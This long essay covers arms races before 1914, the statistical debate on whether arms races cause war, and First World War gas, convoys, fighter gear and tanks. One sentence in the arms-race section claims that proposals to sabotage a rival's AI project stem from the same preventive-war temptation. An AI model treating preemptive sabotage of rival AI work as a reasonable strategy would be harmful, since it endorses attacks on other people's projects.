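The crises also got armies used to taking preparatory steps. In the autumn of 1912 Russia held a trial mobilization and then kept its oldest conscripts in uniform after their release date, which added 350,000 men. By early 1913 Europe had nearly 750,000 more men under arms than its normal peacetime quotas called for.

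### The argument for fighting sooner

In March 1914 the younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, told Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg that Germany was in a fairly strong position. The army had already carried out most of the law of 1913. France had called up two groups of conscripts at once to introduce three-year service, so two thirds of its soldiers were raw. France had started the rifle race in 1886, but it now lacked a good modern rifle and was short of heavy guns.

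None of this would last, because the French reforms would take effect by 1916, and the Russian railways and the Great Programme would follow a year or two later. Germany could not easily respond with another army law. It had paid for the last one with a one-off tax on wealth that needed Socialist votes to pass, and by May 1914 it was clear that parliament would not pay for more.

In early June 1914, weeks before the assassination at Sarajevo, Moltke said: "We are ready—the sooner, the better for us." In July the Saxon military attaché in Berlin reported him as saying that Germany would never again have as good a moment for war, since neither France nor Russia had finished enlarging its army. After the war Bethmann Hollweg admitted that "in a way it was a preventative war". He said the generals had told him that Germany could still fight in 1914 without being defeated, but not two years later.

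Historians disagree about how much this evidence proves. 1914-1918-online, relying heavily on Annika Mombauer's research, concludes that Moltke and other leading officials used the crisis to wage a preventive war, and that this adds to Germany's share of the guilt. Stevenson also thinks the shifting balance encouraged German leaders to risk war. He is not convinced that they enlarged the army in order to start one, although they had been considering war since at least 1912. In the spring of 1914 they were still discussing railways, fortresses and bigger call-ups as ways to keep their advantage.

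These views are largely compatible, because a government can arm to deter its rivals and later decide to fight them. Moltke's remark in June is strong evidence of what he thought, since he made it before there was a crisis to justify. Bethmann Hollweg's admission is weaker evidence, because he made it after the war was lost and it put responsibility for the judgment on the generals. It seems fairly safe to conclude that by July 1914 the men advising the Kaiser thought time was against them. It is harder to show that they would have looked for a war if there had been no assassination at Sarajevo.

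France and Russia had their own reasons to accept the risk. They had given way to Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1905 and 1909 because they felt too weak to fight, but by 1914 they no longer felt that way. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, may also have feared that a newly elected and more left-wing parliament would weaken the three-year law that autumn.

### What made the difference

Stevenson finds the same pattern before the war of 1870. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866, France issued a million chassepot rifles, which were better than the Prussian needle gun. Prussia kept its rifle but bought steel breech-loading artillery from Krupp, which France failed to match. The gap in manpower was greater, as French officers estimated that Prussia had 1.2 million trained soldiers and France 288,000. A French law of 1868 aimed for 800,000 by 1875, though parliament had weakened it.

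In July 1870 the elder Moltke preferred to fight before the French army improved. The French war minister thought his army was ready and feared that parliament would soon cut its budget. The army was far from ready, and the German forces outnumbered the French two to one in the opening battles. In 1870, unlike in 1914, Germany's advantage had not really shrunk, but its generals acted because they expected it to.

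Stevenson concludes that an arms race is most dangerous when one side is about to overtake the other. The declining side is tempted to fight while it can still win, and the rising side is less willing to back down. The same temptation motivates proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds.

This explains 1870 and 1914 better than it explains the peace after 1887, since the German generals of the 1880s had similar fears of falling behind. But Bismarck opposed war then, and the emperor backed him. In 1914 the chancellor shared the generals' fears, and the Kaiser went along after some hesitation. The army also had no plan it trusted in 1887, but by 1914 it had one that would soon be obsolete. The crises of the late 1880s died away, but each crisis after 1908 left somebody determined not to give in next time.

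This creates another danger for a country trying to match its rival, beyond the one Jervis described. A country that is behind is exposed until it catches up, and if its rival can see when that will happen, the rival has a reason to act before then. France and Russia had sensible reasons to rearm, and their programmes might have made them safe by 1917. But they announced the programmes in 1913 and 1914, which frightened Germany before the programmes could protect them.

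### Whether arms races usually lead to war

Three races, all involving Germany, cannot show how often arms races end in war. Lewis Fry Richardson, who modeled arms races as states responding to each other's increases in arms, counted 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. He noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of them, though he suspected the historians had missed some races.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, started a long argument by testing whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars if they followed an arms race. He estimated how fast each side's arms spending was growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. A high result was supposed to mean that both were arming fast. Of 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

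The political scientist Paul Diehl tried to reproduce this in 1983 and could not. The index multiplied two countries' rates of spending growth, so it could count a one-sided buildup as a race. Growth of 12 percent and 1 percent, for example, gives the same product as growth of 3 percent and 4 percent. Wallace had also split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so a few very large wars supplied most of the evidence. When Diehl used his own measure and a revised list of disputes, most of the effect disappeared.

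Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in all of them, and it held without the disputed pairs from the world wars. Many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had both counted as peaceful were between countries that were at war with each other within five years.

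The table gives the main result from Wallace and one each from Diehl and Sample.

| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Diehl's about three times in ten, and one as large as Sample's about three times in ten thousand. The percentages in the two studies are similar, but Sample had three times as many disputes, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

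All these studies looked only at countries already in a dispute, so they would have missed any arms race that deterred both sides from a dispute. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) dealt with this by first identifying arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, then checking what followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, with no sign of deterrence. Yet only 13 of the 79 wars in the study followed an arms race.

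A correlation does not show that the arming caused the wars. Countries arm against enemies they already expect to fight, so the hostility may produce both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers should find out whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to allow for existing hostility by modelling the path to a dispute separately from the path to war, and the association remained. That makes a purely spurious link less likely, but hostility between governments is difficult to measure.

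By contrast, the more recent *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), which covers 161 countries over 75 years, found that higher spending did not raise the risk of conflict in the short run. A 12 percent increase was associated with a fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later, but only by about 2 percent of the average risk. Joint spending by pairs of countries had no significant effect on direct conflict between them. These results are a good reason not to treat every buildup as a step towards war. The study does not test arms races, however, because most of the conflicts were civil wars and a government can spend more without any rival responding.

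Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that whether arms races end in war is not the only measure of their danger. Sometimes a threatened state has no better choice than to arm, even if this provokes a war. A buildup is dangerous when, given the state's situation, it leaves the state less secure than restraint would have. Germany's 1913 army law seems to fit this description. Within a year France had more men in uniform than Germany, and Russia was planning an army that Germany could not afford to match. The German generals could have answered that Russia was recovering anyway, and that Germany would have been weaker still without the law.

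## Poison gas, 1915 to 1918

Germany's plan for a quick victory over France failed in 1914, and by the end of the year the armies on the Western Front were stuck in trenches. Gas was one of several ideas for driving men out of them. Years earlier, the main powers then at war had made promises that they believed ruled out its use.

Their promise, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, came out of a peace conference at The Hague in July 1899. It banned "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". This wording did not cover gas released from cylinders, which was not a projectile, or shells that also scattered shrapnel, because spreading gas was not their sole object. Germany fired such shrapnel shells in October 1914, but the irritant in them was so weak that the British and Indian troops under fire did not notice it, according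 to the historian Simon Jones in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*. The declaration did not restrict research or manufacture, and it would lapse if a country that had not signed it joined the war.

A separate Hague rule banned poison outright. In *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism*, the legal historian Miloš Vec (2017) finds that lawyers before 1915 mostly took this to mean poisoning wells or food, and hardly any considered gas. After the war, German writers argued that gas was not a poison and that France had broken the rules first with tear gas. Vec considers these arguments questionable and found no German publication that called the use of gas illegal.

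The Hague declaration affected how Germany attacked. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led the German gas programme, proposed releasing chlorine from cylinders partly because shells were scarce and partly because this method kept Germany technically within the declaration's rules.

Some other pre-war limits held up better. An 1868 declaration banned incendiary bullets, and *Is arms control over emerging technologies just a peacetime luxury?*, an essay on the Red Cross's law blog, describes how German pilots carried written orders to fire these bullets only at balloons. British and French pilots wanted similar papers because they feared execution if captured with such ammunition, whereas nobody who ordered a gas attack faced a comparable personal risk.

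### Ypres, the first masks and Loos

On 22 April 1915, north of Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine over French and Algerian troops. Most of them ran. The Germans advanced two and a half miles by nightfall, the biggest gain since trench warfare began, but they had no reserves ready to go further. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, had meant the attack mainly as a diversion. Allied propaganda put the dead at 5,000, a figure that still circulates. Jones thinks the number was probably between 800 and 1,400.

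Before the gas attack, at least two German deserters described the plan to the Allies and produced simple masks. The Allies did not take the warning seriously enough because every earlier attempt to use gas had failed.

The Germans believed that the Allies could not retaliate with gas because their chemical industries were much smaller. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army, was less confident, pointing out that the wind on the Western Front usually blew from the west, towards the German lines. The method Germany had introduced suited its enemies better. Over the whole war, Britain launched 150 gas clouds and France 20, while Germany launched 50.

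The Allies developed protection against gas much faster than they copied the weapon. Two days after the first attack, Canadian troops wearing improvised masks held the Germans to a small gain. The masks were wet pads tied over the mouth, some of them soaked in urine. Britain issued a better pad in May and sent out 2.5 million "hypo helmets" in June. These were flannel bags with eyepieces, treated with a chemical solution, worn over the head and tucked into the collar. Harold Hartley, a British gas officer, later wrote that the troops were protected within three weeks. He slightly overstated the speed, since Yorkshire soldiers were complaining in late May that gas had nearly choked them. Even so, the later German attacks around Ypres won only short stretches of trench.

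France also tried to stop the production of gas. On 26 May 1915 its aircraft bombed factories at Ludwigshafen, and it defended the risk to civilians by saying that the gas came from there.

British commanders also wanted gas. Five days after the first attack, the cabinet told Lord Kitchener, the war minister, to "use anything he could get invented". Britain made about a tenth as much chlorine as Germany, and the army took two months just to find a suitable supplier. It released its first cloud at Loos on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. In places the gas helped the infantry forward, but elsewhere it lingered around the British trenches. More than 2,500 British soldiers went to hospital, though Jones says two thirds of them were more frightened than badly hurt. The gas killed seven British soldiers but, as far as anyone reported, none of the German defenders, who all had masks by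 then.

Pads and helmets had made British soldiers safer from chlorine months before Britain copied the weapon, and copying it gave them no further protection.

### Phosgene, shells and the box respirator

The British guessed that Germany would next use phosgene, which is far more toxic than chlorine, and treated a new helmet, the P helmet, to protect against it. 1914-1918-online records that troops at Ypres had the helmet in time for the first German phosgene attack on them in December 1915. This was the only time that troops had protection against a new gas before it was used on them.

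A dense enough cloud of gas could still get through Britain's cloth helmets, so from the autumn of 1916 Britain replaced them with the small box respirator, a face mask with a hose leading to a box of filtering material. Within five months every British soldier at the front had one. The respirator stayed useful for the rest of the war because the army could change the filter to deal with new gases (Fitzgerald, 2008, *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*).

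Meanwhile the armies looked for ways to deliver gas without depending on the wind. France fired phosgene shells at Verdun in February 1916, and Germany had its own lethal shells that spring. The British invented the Livens projector, a crude tube that threw a drum of gas into the enemy's trenches. They fired hundreds or even thousands at once, so the gas often reached soldiers before they could put on their masks.

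The table gives the lag for each copy and each defence. The projector's dates run from its first massed use.

| New method | First use | Rival's copy | Rival's defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine cloud | Germany, April 1915 | Britain, September 1915 (5 months) | Pads within days, helmets in June 1915 (2 months) |
| Phosgene cloud | Germany, December 1915 | Britain, June 1916 (6 months) | P helmet, ready beforehand |
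| Lethal gas shell | France, February 1916 | Germany, March to May 1916 (1 to 3 months; accounts differ) | Better German filter, June 1916 (4 months) |
| Livens projector | Britain, April 1917 | Germany, October 1917 (6 months) | None beyond putting masks on faster |
| Mustard gas | Germany, July 1917 | France, June 1918 (11 months); Britain, September 1918 (14 months) | No full defence |

The Russian army was slow to get both gas masks and gas weapons. The Germans gassed Russian troops west of Warsaw on 31 May 1915. Vladimir Ipatieff, who chaired the Russian army's chemical committee, recalled that the gas poisoned 7,000 to 8,000 men in one night and that most of them died. Historians dispute the Russian figures, but not that Russia struggled to make masks and get them to the front. Russia took over a year to use gas itself, and all the casualties in its second gas attack were Russian.

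### Mustard gas and the factories

On the night of 12 July 1917 the Germans fired 50,000 shells of a new kind, filled with mustard gas, into Ypres. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that evaporates slowly and burns any body tissue it touches. A mask protected the lungs and eyes but not the skin, and the symptoms took hours to appear. British medical posts admitted 2,143 men after this first bombardment, of whom 95 died. The Germans reported that the British guns were almost silent for two days.

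British scientists had already tested mustard gas on cats in 1916 and rejected it as not deadly enough. Production problems delayed the Allied version. German companies had made almost 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes before the war. They could turn to war gases without building a new industry because they had thousands of research chemists and factories that stood partly idle after the British blockade cut off their exports. British manufacturers had no experience of chemical weapons and needed extra facilities, which the government subsidized, according to Arming All Sides' *Poison Gas*.

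Mustard gas was also dangerous to the people who made it. British and French plants were often small and old, and their workers suffered the same injuries as soldiers at the front. Filling shells was the most dangerous job. Fitzgerald describes one British filling plant where a ninth of the workers fell ill or were injured, and another where all of them did. Britain worsened its problems by leaving research, manufacture and military testing under separate bodies until October 1917.

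Allied soldiers felt the delay in getting mustard gas shells. In April 1918 General Rawlinson, who had just seen 1,400 gassed men, asked Winston Churchill, the minister of munitions, when he could have them. British chemists said their existing lethal shells were better, but Rawlinson told Churchill that this was no answer to men who believed the enemy had the advantage. At one point that year the British had about 30,000 men in hospital because of mustard gas.

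Fritz Haber is said to have warned the German High Command in 1917 to use mustard gas only if it was sure of winning within a year, because after that the Allies would have the gas too, and Germany, which was short of materials, would be unable to replace contaminated uniforms. His estimate was nearly exact. By the armistice, American factories could make 900 tons of mustard gas a month and planned to reach 4,000 by January 1919, while Germany made less than 8,000 tons in the whole war.

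In February 1918 the Red Cross appealed to both sides to give up gas, but neither would. The Allies did not trust Germany to keep an agreement, and they had less reason to want one because they were about to catch up.

### Casualties, and why armies kept using gas

Nobody knows how many people gas killed. Jones estimates about 18,000 deaths, less than 0.2 percent of all those on the battlefield. Arming All Sides gives 25,000 for the Western Front alone, and Fitzgerald gives about 90,000 deaths among 1.3 million casualties. Much of the gap is probably due to Russia, where the records are worst. The more reliable figures, in 1914-1918-online, cover the killed and wounded of four countries:

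| | Gas casualties |
|---|---|
| Britain | 186,000 |
| France | 130,000 |
| Germany | 107,000 |
| United States | 73,000 |

Gas also harmed civilians, who often had no masks. A mustard gas bombardment of Armentières in July 1917 injured 675 of them, and 86 died.

By the official British count, 3.3 percent of gassed soldiers died. Of the 160,970 gassed soldiers admitted to British clearing stations after mustard gas appeared, about 1.2 percent died there, a figure that leaves out men who died before arriving or after leaving. An American article of 1935 claimed that bullets and shrapnel had killed 24 percent of the US soldiers they hit, and gas only 2 percent. Admirers of gas cited such figures to argue that it was humane. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol* objects that official statistics left out whole categories of victims, and that nobody yet had figures on long-term effects.

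Masks were the main reason so few men died from gas. They kept chlorine and phosgene out of the lungs, and lung damage caused most of the deaths. Mustard gas, which caused over 80 percent of British gas casualties, injured far more men than it killed.

Yet armies used more gas every year. At the end of the war it filled about a fifth of American shells, a quarter of British ones and a third of French ones. Estimates for Germany range from just over a quarter to a half. Gunners had found that gas was useful even against men in masks. A man who wore a mask for hours became tired and short of breath, saw poorly and could hardly make himself heard. Gas also disabled the horses that brought up ammunition, so it was especially good at silencing enemy artillery. Even when it did not kill soldiers, it removed them from the front. In the American army, recovery from mustard gas took an average of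 46 days.

Defences against gas had changed its purpose, but it remained useful. Germany fired so much of it partly because it was running short of high explosives.

### Whether gas helped anyone

Charles Foulkes, who commanded the British gas troops, wrote in 1936 that gas had "changed the whole character of warfare". He thought that it had hurt German morale in 1918, contributed to the Allied victory and might have been decisive in 1919 had the war continued. But Hartley called gas a valuable supplement to other weapons.

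L. F. Haber, a historian and Fritz Haber's son, concluded the opposite in *The Poisonous Cloud* (1986), judging gas a failure. It was unpredictable, masks made it less effective, and in his view it complicated fighting without changing it as the tank and the aeroplane did. The official British historian, James Edmonds, had written in 1947 that gas "made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

Foulkes is less reliable than Haber. He had an obvious interest in showing that gas worked, he had no evidence about the effects of more than half his brigade's attacks, and much of the evidence he did have came from prisoners and deserters. But Haber holds gas to a high standard for a single weapon. Tanks did not win the war by themselves either, and of the 414 that Britain sent into battle at Amiens on 8 August 1918, only six were still fit to fight four days later. Gas sometimes had large effects. At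 Caporetto in October 1917, the Germans used their copy of the Livens projector to drench Italian positions with phosgene, and then advanced much further than they had at Ypres.

The two men were partly answering different questions. Gas could help the army firing it without giving either side a lasting advantage, because the other side was soon firing it too. It helped attackers most when the defenders had poor protection, as the Russians did. Germany was the only side with mustard gas for eleven months, the longest lead in the table, but it still lost the war.

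### The Geneva Protocol and the Second World War

The victors banned Germany from making or importing gas in 1919 but found it harder to restrain themselves. At the Washington conference that limited battleships, a committee of experts concluded in January 1922 that governments could not prevent research on gas or restrict its manufacture, because the same chemicals had so many peacetime uses. The committee proposed banning only gas attacks on cities and other large groups of civilians. The American delegation overruled its own experts, and the conference adopted a complete ban on using gas, but the treaty never took effect.

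The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 repeated the ban in nearly the same words and added bacteriological weapons. It closed the loopholes in the 1899 declaration by forbidding the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", however an army delivered them. States could still make and stockpile gas, and the protocol had no system of inspection. The United States signed it in 1925 and ratified it in 1975.

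Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1936, and Japan used it in China from 1937. Yet Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union never used it against one another on the battlefields of the Second World War, despite large stockpiles.

One explanation is deterrence. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book of that name, reports that the Western Allies would have used gas only if the enemy used it first, and that the Axis states knew the Allies had it. This fits the cases of Ethiopia and China, neither of which could retaliate with gas. But both sides could retaliate in 1916 too, and neither was deterred. Perhaps retaliation had since become more frightening. Between the wars, writers on air power expected bombers to carry gas to cities, and Ellen Wilkinson, a British Member of Parliament, warned in 1927 that chemical bombs would make cities uninhabitable.

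Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), argue that deterrence alone does not explain the restraint and that a norm against gas must be part of the explanation. A later statistical study by Kovačević, Afrimadona and Claar favoured the norm over deterrence. A reply, *Gas, Norms, and Statistics*, found problems with the study's data and its treatment of alternatives, and called the question open. Grunden and Tuovinen, in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), rate the protocol a qualified success at best, because deterrence and the weapons' practical drawbacks may account for much of the restraint.

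Armies may also not have wanted gas much. Jones thinks they did not use it because other weapons worked better. Legro (2000) points out that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready when war began. Early victories without gas and a growing shortage of raw materials then made it a low priority, apart from any fear of retaliation.

An episode from July 1944 supports this last explanation. Churchill, now prime minister, was keen to use gas against Germany, so neither deterrence nor the norm was restraining him much. His Chiefs of Staff advised against it, and he gave way without being convinced. The historian Ulf Schmidt suggests that the chiefs may have exaggerated how ready the Allies were, to look prepared while they argued for waiting. Their motives are less clear than Churchill's, because officers can dislike a weapon for being useless, dishonourable or likely to provoke retaliation.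 They also judged the risk without knowing that Germany had developed nerve gas, which Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about until the war was over.

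## Submarines, fighter aircraft and tanks: countering without copying

Gas masks protected British soldiers months before their army had gas of its own. At sea, the submarine was the weapon that most threatened Britain, and Britain already had it. In 1914 it had 75 submarines, the largest force in the world, and Germany had 30, according to 1914-1918-online's *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016). But British submarines could do very little to protect merchant ships from German ones.

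### The submarine campaign of 1917

Under international law, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to hit, and it had no room for prisoners. In unrestricted submarine warfare, submarines ignored the rules and sank merchant ships without warning. Germany tried this in 1915 and sank the liner Lusitania that May, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. It stopped after American protests, tried again in early 1916, and stopped again after further protests.

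By the end of 1916 the German navy was willing to risk war with the United States. It calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month for six months would make Britain surrender before American soldiers could affect the outcome. The submarine campaign began on 1 February 1917 with 105 U-boats. The United States declared war on 6 April.

Submarines had sunk an average of 268,500 tons of shipping a month in the last four months of 1916, according to *The Crisis of the Naval War* (1920) by Sir John Jellicoe, the professional head of the Royal Navy during the campaign. The table gives British figures for what followed, including Allied and neutral ships.

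| 1917 | Tons sunk by U-boats |
|---|---|
| February | 497,095 |
| March | 553,189 |
| April | 867,834 |
| May | 589,603 |
| June | 674,458 |
| July | 545,021 |
| August | 509,142 |

Britain first tried to hunt the U-boats with patrols, decoy ships and mines, though many of the mines failed to explode. It also sent its own submarines after them, which sank more U-boats in 1917 than in earlier years and made the rest wary of surfacing in daylight. But Jellicoe admits that successful attacks were rare, because a submarine was slow under water and usually sighted its target too late to get into position. Britain could achieve little by retaliating against German merchant ships, because its blockade had already stopped most of Germany's overseas trade.

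The answer was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing together, escorted by warships. The Admiralty decided in late April 1917 to try convoys on the ocean routes, and a trial convoy from Gibraltar reached England in May. At first only about 40 percent of the ships coming home across the Atlantic sailed in convoy, but the navy later extended the system to all of them.

Convoys worked partly because they were hard to find. Suppose a U-boat can see a ship from 10 miles away. A ship sailing alone is then visible to any U-boat waiting in a strip of sea 20 miles wide along its course. Twenty ships sailing separately have 20 such strips, but in a convoy two miles wide they share a single strip 22 miles wide. Most U-boats would therefore see nothing, and one that found the convoy could sink only a few ships before the escorts attacked it.

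U-boat crews also used their radios carelessly, according to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare. The British could work out the U-boats' rough positions, which were seldom precise enough for hunting them but let convoys go around them. In August 1917 the commander of U-94 was already predicting that convoys could drastically reduce shipping losses.

Even in December 1917, a bad month for convoys, U-boats sank only 6 of the 412 ships in 34 homeward convoys, according to British figures that an American staff officer circulated to his destroyers (Pringle (1918), in *Captain Joel R. Poinsett Pringle, Chief of Staff, Destroyer Flotillas*). A press report from the last days of the war, Australian and N.Z. Cable Association's *The Submarine War*, put losses at about 10 percent of ships before convoys and 1 percent after. Of the 1,757 larger ships that U-boats sank in British home waters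 during the unrestricted campaign, 1,500 were sailing alone.

Convoys can't explain all of the early improvement, since losses fell by a third in May, when hardly any ocean trade was in convoy. But they kept working as the system grew. When the U-boats moved to coastal waters in early 1918 to catch ships that had left their convoys, Britain organized coastal convoys too. By March 1918 the Allies were replacing ships faster than they lost them.

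### Why the Admiralty resisted convoys

Navies had used convoys for centuries, and politicians kept asking about them. *Naval Operations, Volume 5* (Newbolt, 1931), the official British history, describes a meeting in November 1916 at which David Lloyd George, soon to be prime minister, suggested that three warships might escort a dozen merchant ships. Jellicoe replied that merchant ships would never keep close enough together. He also thought a convoy was too big a target. In a pamphlet of January 1917, the Admiralty advised ships to sail singly, on the grounds that a larger group gave a submarine a better chance of hitting something.

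The merchant captains agreed with the navy. In February 1917 a group of them told the Admiralty that only two or perhaps three ships could safely sail together. Many of their best officers had joined the navy, and their ships' engines could not make the small changes of speed that a formation required. A convoy would also have to travel at the speed of its slowest ship, and all its ships would reach port at once and wait to unload.

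The most serious objection was the shortage of escorts. The naval staff estimated that it needed 81 destroyers or sloops (small escort ships) for the ships coming home across the Atlantic and 44 more for those going out. At the end of February it had 40. The main British fleet had about 100 destroyers, but Jellicoe thought it needed nearly all of them in case the German fleet came out to fight.

*Defeating the U-boat* (Breemer, 2010) blames the culture of the naval profession for an "obstinate refusal" to consider convoys seriously. Jellicoe insists that the Admiralty started them as soon as it had the ships. He was defending his own record, and the pamphlet weakens his claim, because its main argument would have applied however many destroyers he had. By the spring there was also some evidence in favour of convoys. Ships carrying coal to France had been crossing the Channel in convoy since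 March, mostly with slow trawlers as escorts, and by the end of August only 14 of 8,825 had been lost. These ships were small and hard to torpedo, so the Admiralty could not assume that ocean convoys would do as well. The shortage of destroyers better explains why the convoy system took so long to expand after April, even with American help.

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about copying a weapon, but countering one can require just as much reorganization. To run convoys, the state had to tell thousands of privately owned ships when, where and how fast to sail, and their captains had to learn a kind of seamanship they had said was impossible.

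### Firing through the propeller

A pilot could shoot most accurately with a machine gun fixed to the front of the aircraft, because he could aim by pointing the aircraft at his target. But most fast aircraft also had the propeller in front, and the bullets would have hit its blades. Synchronizing gear linked the gun to the engine so that the gun fired only when no blade was in the way. This was difficult to build because the propeller's speed varied and machine guns did not fire at perfectly regular intervals, as Military Wiki explains. French and German engineers had both experimented with the idea before the war. The Germans were the first to get it working well enough for regular service, on the Fokker Eindecker in mid-1915.

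The Eindecker was otherwise unremarkable, but the British and French aircraft it met were poorly armed. The New Zealand history site NZHistory describes a steep increase in Allied losses from late 1915 to the middle of 1916, which became known as the "Fokker Scourge". In January 1916, according to the modelling magazine Info Eduard, British commanders ordered three other aircraft to escort each reconnaissance machine, so each mission now needed four aircraft instead of one.

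*The War in the Air* credits four Allied types with beating the Eindecker, none of which had synchronizing gear. Three were British "pushers" (the Gun Bus, the FE2b and the DH2), with the engine and propeller behind the crew, so nothing blocked a gun at the front. The fourth, the French Nieuport 11, had its propeller in front but its gun on the upper wing, high enough to fire over the blades. France was also ahead in developing and producing engines, and it built the Nieuport fighters in large numbers, according to 1914-1918-online. By July 1916 the Eindecker was obsolete, and Oswald Boelcke, one of its best-known pilots, called that July and August the blackest days in the history of German military aviation.

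The Allies could not rely on these designs for long. Pushers needed a framework of struts to hold the tail, which slowed them down. In the autumn of 1916 Germany regained the advantage with the Albatros, a faster fighter with two synchronized guns. By then the Allies were fitting their own synchronizing gear, and in 1917 most new fighters on both sides had it. Designing around the problem had ended the first German lead about as quickly as copying could have, but the Allies eventually had to copy the gear too.

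### Tanks from the Somme to Amiens

Britain built the tank to get soldiers past barbed wire and machine guns. It was an armoured vehicle on tracks that could crush wire and cross trenches. The army first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It deployed 49, of which 31 crossed the German lines, according to 1914-1918-online.

The British used more than 400 tanks at Cambrai in November 1917. Artillery normally spent days cutting the enemy's wire before an attack, which revealed where the attack would come. Blaber (2015), in *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918*, explains that the tanks made this bombardment unnecessary and so helped restore surprise. The British advanced up to five miles, but German counterattacks took back much of the ground within weeks.

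The Germans had begun looking for countermeasures at once. According to Blumberg, within a week of the Somme attack they had learned enough from captured crews and documents to have a good idea of what the tank could and could not do. Infantrymen fired at the openings in the armour and tied several grenades together to break the tracks, and gunners fired field guns directly at any tank in view. *First World War Anti-tank Measures* lists armour-piercing bullets that ordinary rifles could fire, and a large anti-tank rifle that reached the troops in March 1918. Germany had made 14,700 of these anti-tank rifles by the end of the war.

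On 8 August 1918 the British attacked near Amiens with 430 tanks, by Blaber's count, and broke through the German line. Three days later they had 38 in action. Other counts are lower. German guns had knocked out many, and others had broken down, got stuck or run out of fuel. Some still worked, but their crews were too ill to continue.

A heavy tank could fight for about three days. The newest model, the Mark V, was expected to run for only 200 miles before parts of its tracks wore out, and spare parts were scarce because factories had concentrated on finishing tanks. Exhaust fumes leaked into the cabin, and crews could manage about eight hours in the heat and carbon monoxide before needing two days' rest.

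Most of the damaged tanks were repairable. Of 582 sent for salvage between 8 August and 27 September, the workshops wrote off only 14. But repairs took time, and the front was moving. The tanks had trouble keeping up with the infantry, and commanders began to send them into action a few at a time. One battalion learned the details of a 21 September attack at four o'clock the previous afternoon. Eight of its 11 tanks reached the starting line, and six of those were knocked out.

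German defences also improved. The share of tanks that the Germans knocked out in action rose from about 25 percent in August to 40 percent in September. By 9 November the British battalions had 240 tanks, down from 630 on the eve of Amiens. Blaber suspects that the battalions could have had more if the Tank Corps had not been saving men and machines for 1919, since its training schools held another 205 tanks.

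### Whether Germany should have built more tanks

Germany's own tank, the A7V, first went into battle in March 1918, a year and a half after the Somme. It needed a crew of 18, overheated easily and could travel only 24 kilometres. Germany built 20, while the Allies built more than 6,000 tanks, according to 1914-1918-online. German troops also used captured British tanks.

Between the wars, enthusiasts for armoured warfare treated this as a historic blunder by generals who did not understand technology. They could point to Erich Ludendorff. On 11 August 1918, when he was directing the German war effort, he passed on his staff officers' explanation of the defeat at Amiens, which WWI Today reproduces. The first reason was that massed tanks had come out of the fog behind the German troops, who "lost their heads". The other two were badly organized defences and too little artillery for the reserves.

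History Hit's *Predecessors of the Panzers* defends the German decision. An army on the defensive had little use for tanks, and the war ministry warned that mass production would take material from U-boats and shell fuses. Weapons and Warfare suggests that the Germans might have been able to defeat a large tank attack in 1918 if they had not worn out their army that spring. But it acknowledges that the Germans moved many field guns close to the front to shoot at tanks directly, and that these guns suffered heavy casualties and could no longer do their normal work.

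The point about material is strong, because Germany was short of nearly everything and could not have come close to matching Allied production. The point about defence is weaker, because in March 1918 Germany launched its biggest offensive in the west since 1914, and an attacking army could have used tanks. Still, more guns and better-prepared positions would probably have done more than A7Vs to stop British tanks. Germany was slow with countermeasures too, since its anti-tank rifle took as long to reach the troops as its tank did.

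### Biddle's argument about tactics and organization

In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British front with only a handful of tanks and advanced about 40 miles. Their offensive, one of the main cases in *Military Power* (2004) by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle, counts against the common assumption that the tank ended the trench stalemate.

Biddle argues that armies had learned a new way of fighting, which he calls the "modern system". Attackers stopped advancing in dense lines. They moved in small groups from one piece of cover to the next, while artillery and machine guns kept the defenders from shooting back. Defenders learned to hide, spread their positions over several miles and hold troops back for a counterattack. An army that fights this way can survive very powerful weapons, while other armies suffer more as weapons improve. In March 1918 the Germans had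 mastered the attacking side of the system, but the British had not yet mastered the defending side. Biddle contrasts this with Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked in Normandy with hundreds of tanks and heavy bombers but failed to break through a deep German defence.

What happened to the British tanks after Amiens fits this argument well. J. F. C. Fuller, a senior staff officer in the Tank Corps, complained that infantry commanders whistled for tanks as if they were taxis. He wanted the tanks to silence the machine guns that held up the infantry, and the infantry to silence the field guns that destroyed the tanks. One battalion that had trained with Australian infantry attacked successfully with them, and credited its success largely to that training.

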